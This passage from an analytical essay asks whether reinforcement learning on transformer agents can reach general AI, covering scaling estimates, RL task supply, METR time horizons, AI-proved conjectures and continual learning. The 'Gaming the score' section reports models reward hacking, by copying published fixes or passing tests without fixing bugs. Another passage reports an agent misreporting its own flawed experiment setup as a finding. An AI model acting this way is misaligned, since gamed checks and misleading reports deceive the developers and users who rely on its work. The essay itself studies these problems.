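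It is also unclear whether RL follows a scaling law in general. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch on two computer games. The agents' average scores were hard to predict, so the researchers compared agents on identical game levels and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. In Craftax, a survival game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the agent with ten times the compute would get the higher score about 78% of the time. An Elo rating has no maximum, so whether RL seems to hit a ceiling depends partly on the measure. Over one stretch of the Craftax results, the best model size fell as compute rose, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

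### Ten thousand times the compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated that a model needs 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking per answer.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on the AIME mathematics competition. In one, about 100 times more RL raised the score from 33% to 66%. In the other, about 100 times more computation per answer raised it from 20% to 80%. A tenfold increase in RL therefore added 16 or 17 points, while a tenfold increase in computation per answer added 30. Ord treats the gain from RL as half the gain from computation per answer, so climbing from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this estimate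 well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

Companies could afford increases of that size at first because they had started with so little RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used only 3.75% as much compute as the pretraining before it, according to figures from Khatri and colleagues. But in July 2025 a chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From that point, using ten times as much compute for RL multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute, which nobody could supply. He concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer thinking, which requires more compute every time someone uses the model.

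If Ord is right, the strong version of the claim might be true in principle and still be unaffordable in practice.

### One bit per attempt

Ord had offered a reason for this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Late in pretraining, each token still gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, a whole attempt gives at most

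H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits, where p is the chance of success. This comes to 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and only 0.14 bits when it succeeds 2% of the time. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, RL yields at most a thirty-thousandth as much information per token as pretraining does. At a million tokens, it yields at most a three-millionth. Harder tasks need longer attempts, so the disadvantage grows as agents take on longer work.

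*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count but argues that these few bits are far more useful than the bits from pretraining. Most of what a model learns from a page of text is irrelevant to any particular task, whereas the reward depends only on whether the attempt worked. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, for example, yielded at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At 3 bits per token, pretraining had supplied about 44 trillion bits. The essay concedes that RL could never supply enough bits to teach a model language from scratch.

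Ord's explanation also had a gap, which a commenter pointed out in *How well does RL scale* (2025), an online discussion of his estimate. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would start later but rise just as steeply. The curve is flatter only if the inefficiency gets worse during training. Ord agreed and suggested that this could happen partly because answers get longer. In DeepSeek's run, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps, which halves the slope. The commenter guessed that RL would eventually need 1,000 to 10,000 times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining, whereas Ord had estimated a million times more.

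### How Ord's estimate has held up

In the same discussion, another commenter objected that Ord had overlooked the purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping a model. The commenter asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model by thinking 100 times longer. Ord agreed that most of the benefit of RL came from enabling longer thinking. He worried that customers would then have to pay for that thinking, and that someone who spends a dollar a day on AI won't spend a thousand.

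Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) argues that the cost of inference won't stay high. By its rough estimate, the price of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 and another needed 5 million that December. Each token cost more by then, but the total price still fell by about two-thirds. If prices fell tenfold a year, a job that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $500 two years later.

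Epoch AI also thinks Ord has too little data to support a figure like 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the hundredfold range from the logarithmic scale. More importantly, a better training method can make the curve steeper. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, their recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's.

Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5, and thought that progress would then probably slow. Progress has not slowed so far. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) still attributed major gains to rising RL compute. METR, which tests AI models, found in November 2026 that the length of the tasks these models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months when Ord wrote.

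This is evidence against an early slowdown, but it doesn't show that RL scales well, because developers were improving everything else at the same time. Ord had also assumed that pretraining had more or less stalled, which now looks doubtful, since Kimi K3 has four times as many weights as the base model behind DeepSeek-R1. His figure of 10,000 is a fair reading of a few charts from OpenAI's first reasoning models, but it is not a general law, and Epoch AI was right to expect better methods to change it. His point about who pays for long thinking has held up better, since agents still use a lot of tokens on hard tasks.

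### The supply of tasks

More computing power helps only if the model has something worthwhile to practise on. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that sell them RL environments. An environment might be a copy of a code repository, a spreadsheet program or an imitation of the messaging app Slack. Each task in it needs instructions and a grader.

A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product can cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, ignoring the cost of the environments. Laboratories spend far more than that on computing, and the people interviewed thought quality was a harder problem than cost. Experts are fairly easy to find, but it is difficult to manage many of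 them and check that they aren't getting a language model to write the tasks.

Poor tasks also waste compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, cost $480. Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400, more than most tasks cost to make. Mechanize builds environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is correct.

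Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time at the start. One suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves. Developers can repeat tasks to some extent. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites a study of Qwen models in which up to 25 passes through the same problems worked nearly as well as new ones.

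In some subjects a program can write the tasks. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 environments that generate unlimited problems and check the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running code. The model starts with the easiest lists, and the program adds a harder level whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current ones right. Other environments use problems that are much easier to check than to solve, such as Sudoku.

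A 1.5-billion-weight model from the ProRL project had already had more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL and had almost stopped improving. Training it on the new environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing its old training used more than three times as much compute and raised the average by only 0.49 points. So at least part of the model's apparent ceiling came from the problems it was trained on. This is encouraging for the strong version of the claim. But the benchmarks covered mathematics, code and logic, where programs can easily generate and check problems, and nobody has a similar generator for legal advice or good management.

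### Gaming the score

The people Barber and Denain interviewed said their main worry about quality was reward hacking. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug may search the web for the published solution or copy the real fix from the project's later history. Developers usually have to revise a grader many times before it stops rewarding such tricks. Models' behavior had improved in the year before the interviews, but the problem was still a top priority.

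Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to reward hacking because real successes are rare. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a difficult repair. One fixes the fault, and three pass the tests without fixing it. GRPO gives all four the same advantage, so three of the four attempts it reinforces are cheating. More RL gives the model more chances to find such loopholes, so graders have to improve as training grows.

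A grader can also be too crude even when the model doesn't cheat. Many programs pass the same unit tests, but some are much easier for the next engineer to understand and change. Unless the grader measures this, RL doesn't reward the model for writing the better design.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, made a similar but broader criticism. The Decoder reported in *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* that he called reward functions "super sus" and considered them unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He thought people learn in much more powerful ways that nobody has yet properly invented for machines, a view close to that of people who think a breakthrough is missing. Yet he also expected RL to keep growing and considered it better than imitating human answers. He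 was optimistic about environments in which models act and see the consequences.

Karpathy sounded more favourable in his review of 2025, which Barber and Denain quote. He wrote that models trained on many verifiable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to people. This doesn't withdraw his earlier criticism, since a reward can teach useful reasoning in mathematics and still be a poor guide to work that no program can grade.

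### Does the skill carry over to work that is hard to score?

Much of the work in an economy can't be checked automatically. This would hardly matter if training on scored tasks also made models better at everything else. The little public evidence on this suggests that skills carry over well to similar tasks and much less well to distant ones.

Even within mathematics, gains from training transfer only partly. Most of the later gains in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run were confined to the training problems. Khatri and colleagues found that with small batches, a model could keep improving on new problems from the same collection while its scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising. Larger batches fixed this, which suggests that some failures to generalise come from the training method and can be fixed with ordinary changes to it.

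Training on a wider range of tasks also helps. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their environments out of training and found that models did better on these unfamiliar puzzles the more environments they had trained on. But all the puzzles had exact answers.

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison by reporting results for each stage of DeepSeek-R1's training. RL with automatic checks raised the score on AlpacaEval, the test of general answers, by only 5.7 points. The last stage, which added preference rewards, raised it by 25.5. So practice on checkable problems seems to have helped a little with open-ended requests, but training on those requests directly helped far more. The 5.7 points may overstate the transfer, since the earlier stage also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which a judge would probably prefer.

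Ord expects poor transfer between tasks to become a bigger problem as developers rely more on RL. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose deliberately, so a better base model tends to improve at many things at once, whereas RL improves the skills developers select. In DeepMind's early work on Atari games, training on one game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. A large pretrained model starts with much broader knowledge than those agents had, so the Atari results are a reason for concern but not strong evidence that it will have the same problem.

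Developers can partly avoid the problem by paying for tasks in every valuable line of work. They are already moving from mathematics and code to expense reports, customer databases and slides, and a model can grade some of the results against written criteria. If they covered enough occupations, they might reach AGI in the economic sense even if skills transferred only modestly between tasks. This would be much harder for work whose quality takes months or years to become clear, such as choosing a research direction or running a company. An agent would get very few rewards from such work, and they would arrive long after the decisions that earned them.

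## What can these agents do, and where do they fail?

In the autumn of 2026, transformer agents proved several of the best-known open conjectures in mathematics. In the same months, Epoch AI found that the best of these agents could not do its staff's ordinary work to an acceptable standard. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a research plan is good, which helps explain the difference.

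### How long a task can they finish?

The most widely cited measure of agents is METR's time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. METR's method assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

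Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the model runs, so a model may spend 20 minutes on a task that takes a person ten hours.

A model can have a long horizon and still be unreliable. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.9 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 2 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of under 4 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore also gives an 80% horizon for each model.

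Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, at around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the paper's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours around September 2028.

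The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that size equals only about four months of progress. An untested possibility is that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could affect the trend itself.

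In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% was possible. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the recent growth, which happened on longer tasks.

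### Research inside the laboratories

METR's tasks have clear success criteria, which work inside a company usually lacks, so OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is a useful second measure. It estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models for users. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably kept many that they expected an agent to get wrong. So the 46% average is probably higher than the share of all such tasks that agents could do.

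Agents needed more human help on longer tasks. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), when agents succeeded at tasks that took them four to eight hours, a person had usually intervened at least once. Very little of the work researchers delegated was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data like this should replace the benchmark trend. He used models' benchmark scores to estimate their METR horizons at 80% reliability. The estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

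Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap, partly because, as he notes, some real research tasks may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, a model would need to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which would shorten its 80% horizon almost fivefold on the curve above. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. So the gap between tidy tasks and real work is large, but closer to tenfold than fortyfold.

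Agents with these limits can still speed up research a good deal. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

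### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed, with velocity u,

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where p is pressure, ν is viscosity and f is any outside force. The term (u·∇)u represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can concentrate it in a small space. The term νΔu is friction, which spreads it out again. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether friction always wins, or whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars, and the official wording accepts a blow-up caused by a smooth outside force.

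On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published such a blow-up, with a computer-checked proof. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical fellow computer scientists would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He is impatient with critics who chose a new test once AI had done so. The result is strong evidence of raw ability.

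It is much harder to interpret as evidence of originality. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the main idea and the agents carried it out. That would still be remarkable, since a plan for a proof can fail at any of hundreds of technical steps. If OpenAI is right, its agents reached an approach similar to that of two leading experts without their help. No public evidence settles which account is right. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen with no outside force, so the stronger result came from people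 and models working together.

### A proof that surprised a specialist

The Unique Games Conjecture gives a clearer view of originality. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables that each take one of k labels. Every constraint links two variables so that the label of one fixes the label of the other. With seven labels, for example, a constraint could be x − y = 3, where the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 7. If one assignment satisfies every constraint, you can easily find it by picking a variable, trying each of its labels and following the consequences.

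The difficulty starts when a few constraints have to fail. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, for any small fraction ε, there is some number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where no assignment satisfies more than ε of them. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as thousands of problems with no known fast solution. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the answer even slightly better than a standard method does.

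A proof has to turn a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. The usual way is to encode each label with enough redundancy that a test reading only a couple of positions will catch most invalid entries. The classic choice, the long code, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the label. With 10 labels there are 2^10 such questions, so each label takes 1,024 bits. A noise test then compares positions whose questions differ only slightly and should usually have the same answer.

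OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for many years, read it that night. In messages that Aaronson published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It used "some crazy recursive construction" instead of the long code or its more compact alternative, the short code. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

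This is good evidence that models can do more than rearrange constructions already in the literature, since Moshkovitz knew the standard codes well and this wasn't one of them. It is still compatible with the narrower claim that RL builds new skills out of old ones. But if recombining old skills can produce something a specialist finds alien, the limits of recombination matter less than they seemed to.

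Moshkovitz also called the proof "horribly written". It cited irrelevant papers and relied on earlier techniques without explaining why known impossibility results didn't rule them out. She had to ask GPT-6 Astra what the proof's central component was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. The proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean accepts unclear proofs as readily as clear ones, so rewarding a model for passing Lean's check doesn't train it to explain its proofs.

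Human researchers were not far behind, at least on related questions. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI result.

According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt each, and the proof was one of 372 solutions or partial solutions that OpenAI released that day. That is about 9%, which is extraordinary for open research problems, but the model made little headway on most of them, and people hear mainly about the successes.

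### Work that needs judgement

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on five kinds of task from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It scored the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised everything they produced.

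The failures were seldom simple mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities, when a careful researcher would have suspected the setup. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart so crowded that its point was hard to see.

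A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer or competing models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

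That preference may be the most important of these faults. If an agent can tell good work from bad, it can revise until the work is good and grade its own practice. Otherwise it will stop too early, and training it on its own judgements would reinforce its errors.

METR found something similar when it added open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

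Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at Wharton, reached a more favourable verdict from the same kind of evidence. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. When asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sales reps. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped before testing whether the model could run the business, and doubted that it could do so alone.

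Mollick also asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Each time Mollick complained, the model fixed the problem in minutes, but it never identified a problem on its own. He wondered whether this was a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. Unclear instructions surely explain some of it, but employers pay experienced people partly because they need less instruction.

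The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test, based on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%.

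| Source | Work | How success was judged | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Long technical tasks | Checkable answers | Half of tasks that take a person up to 27 hours |
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated | OpenAI's estimate | 46% without help |
| Hong | Epoch AI's own work | Criteria for employees | No task up to standard, 82% of criteria met on average |
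| Center for AI Safety | Freelance projects | Comparison with a professional's work | 15.8% |

Results get worse as the judging moves from automatic checks to a demanding human reader, as we would expect if RL mostly improves what can be measured. But the tasks also differ in other ways. A freelance animation requires good vision and the use of unfamiliar software, and a new employee at Epoch would get weeks of feedback that the models never had. How much an agent could learn from such feedback is a separate question.

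The low scores are also rising quickly. The freelance figure grew sixfold, and OpenAI's doubled in seven months. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The low scores don't look permanent, but they do mean that a forecast based on mathematics or coding alone would put AGI too early.

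### Physical work

Everything above happens on a computer. Mollick's definition explicitly excludes the physical world, and he notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. Kahn reports a warning from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that AI models increasingly help command robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. However, commanding a working robot is easier than learning to use hands.

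The same method can train a robot. In November 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its developers started with a pretrained vision and language model, trained it on demonstrations, then used RL on its own attempts together with corrections from people. The robot learned to fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, training on its own experience more than doubled the jobs it finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. However, the developers specialised the model for each job, so this is still some way from a general-purpose kitchen robot.

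Getting enough practice is the main difficulty, because a robot can't attempt tasks faster than real time. If folding a shirt takes two minutes, one robot working without stopping could make 720 attempts a day, and would need about 20 years to match the 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. A thousand robots could do it in about a week, but at considerable expense, and the shirts would have to be unfolded after each attempt. Simulation helps only to the extent that simulated cloth behaves like real cloth. If the definition of AGI includes manual work, there is still little evidence that transformer agents will meet it.

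### Where the credit belongs

A system that proves a famous conjecture combines a pretrained network, a lot of RL training, thousands of parallel attempts, a proof checker and the software that connects them. Critics and enthusiasts tend to credit different parts for the proof.

Search alone explains little of what these agents can do. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, but if one in a million does, the chance is only about 1%. A system that guessed at random would be so unlikely to produce a long proof that no feasible number of agents would help. Pretraining and RL raise each attempt's chance of success from practically nothing to a level where search is useful.

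The checker matters because it identifies the successes. Ten correct proofs among 10,000 documents that all claim to be correct would be nearly useless if experts had to read them all. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the most extreme case so far. In November, Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalised form of the hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and the proof came with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Because Lean checks the proof, people have to confirm only that the theorem at the top means what it should.

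Scaffolds make a smaller difference. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, by changing two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could compress a long input. The Center for AI Safety tested three new models with stronger scaffolds, so some of the jump from 2.5% is due to the scaffolds. But the models' scores differed widely, at 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The trained weights probably account for most of that spread.

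The ability doesn't seem to depend on one company's secret method either. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI, rival laboratories with similar methods, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers, grows faster than any polynomial in n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lower bound was exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) and OpenAI's was a slightly weaker exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))).

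None of these results isolates the transformer's contribution. The laboratories don't publish the architecture of their best models, and nobody has given another kind of network the same data, training and tools. The evidence supports large-scale pretraining followed by RL much more directly than it supports the transformer's attention mechanism.

### Are the tools a different kind of AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of neural networks as a complete route to AGI, thinks that successes with tools partly support his view. In a 2025 essay about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, he argued that such models do better when they can write code and have an ordinary interpreter run it. An interpreter is a symbolic program, which applies fixed rules to explicit symbols, as an algebra program does. In his view, the developers had built a neurosymbolic system, a hybrid of neural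 networks and symbolic AI, while presenting it as a triumph of scaling.

He is right about the description. Lean is purely symbolic software, and without it nobody would yet trust a proof of 17.4 million lines. This counts against the view that a neural network will reach AGI with no symbolic help at all.

The usual reply is that the trained model chooses how to use the tools. It decides what to try, writes it in a form that Lean can read, interprets the error messages and tries something else. Lean doesn't suggest what to prove, and the strange code in the Unique Games proof didn't come from Lean. Mathematicians use computer algebra too, and few people conclude that the software is doing the mathematics. Earlier symbolic AI failed largely because programmers had to make such decisions by hand.

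The reply seems stronger than the objection on this point. The weak version of the claim requires only that the transformer do a good part of the thinking, and here it clearly does. The middle version also holds, because engineers can connect known tools such as proof checkers and interpreters to a model without a breakthrough.

Marcus's argument is stronger for work such as legal strategy and research planning, which has no equivalent of Lean and where agents do worst. Agents may do worse there because the symbolic part of the system was what made them reliable elsewhere, or because RL had no good reward to learn from. These explanations are hard to separate in mathematics, where a checker can both supply the reward during training and filter the answers afterwards.

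One way to separate them is to test a trained model without its tools. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. This shows that a trained network can carry out a rigorous argument by itself, which makes the lack of a good reward the more likely reason for its failures elsewhere. Olympiad proofs are only a few pages long, though, so the result doesn't show that a model could manage the Unique Games proof unaided.

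## Can a model with fixed weights learn on the job?

A new employee at Epoch AI might make many of the mistakes that its models made, but would make fewer each month. The models would not improve, because an agent's weights stay the same while it works. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, and many researchers consider it the most important ability that transformer agents lack. They disagree about whether notes and long inputs can substitute for it, and how hard it would be to let the weights change.

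### Why developers freeze the weights

Training a network on something new can make it worse at what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 0.5, so it correctly outputs 1 for the input (1, 1). It then trains on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 0.5 for the old one. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both examples, and training on both in turn would have found them. This is why developers often mix old data in with the new.

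Networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that earlier training makes them worse at learning later tasks. An agent that kept learning over a long period would have to avoid both problems.

It is unclear how serious these problems are for very large models. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that earlier research exaggerated them by using small networks. Wider networks forget less, and so do pretrained ones. Developers also train language models in several very different stages, which could not work if each wiped out the one before. But *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The problems may be real but fixable, since NVIDIA was able to repair the forgetting that software training caused in Nemotron 3.5 Super. A team that tests each new version can manage such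 repairs, but they are much harder for a model that updates itself every night at thousands of companies.

Developers have other reasons to keep the weights fixed. Serving every customer from one copy of the weights is cheaper than storing and running a different version for each. If a model learned from all its conversations, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually erode its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning.

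### Does copying a learner teach a model to learn?

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to learn more like the brain does, argued that longer inputs and better notes could not replace changes to the weights. He thinks discussions of continual learning often confuse keeping track of information with building new knowledge. A 15-year-old can become a world expert in some field over 20 years, and he says no system of notepads could substitute for those years of learning.

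Byrnes first argues that a model pretrained to imitate people doesn't pick up their way of learning. He takes the example of DeepMind's deep Q network, which taught itself to play Atari games by RL. Suppose a transformer watches this network play the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement, and learns to predict each move. Its developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue the game by itself. Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it played far better than anything it had seen.

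The deep Q network improved because a program kept changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of those changes using only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads its input. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually find the network's learning algorithm and run it, but training a transformer searches only among things a transformer can compute. Byrnes thinks those don't realistically include a completely different learning algorithm running for millions of steps. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a subject the model knows, but it can't imitate his learning process well enough to carry on into a subject nobody has written about.

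This argument applies most directly to base models. RL rewards results rather than imitation, so RL on a long enough task could reward a model for learning something early and using it later. But the weights are also frozen after RL, so Byrnes needs a further argument about what a frozen network can do.

### The linear algebra test

Byrnes imagines training a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its input. He strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

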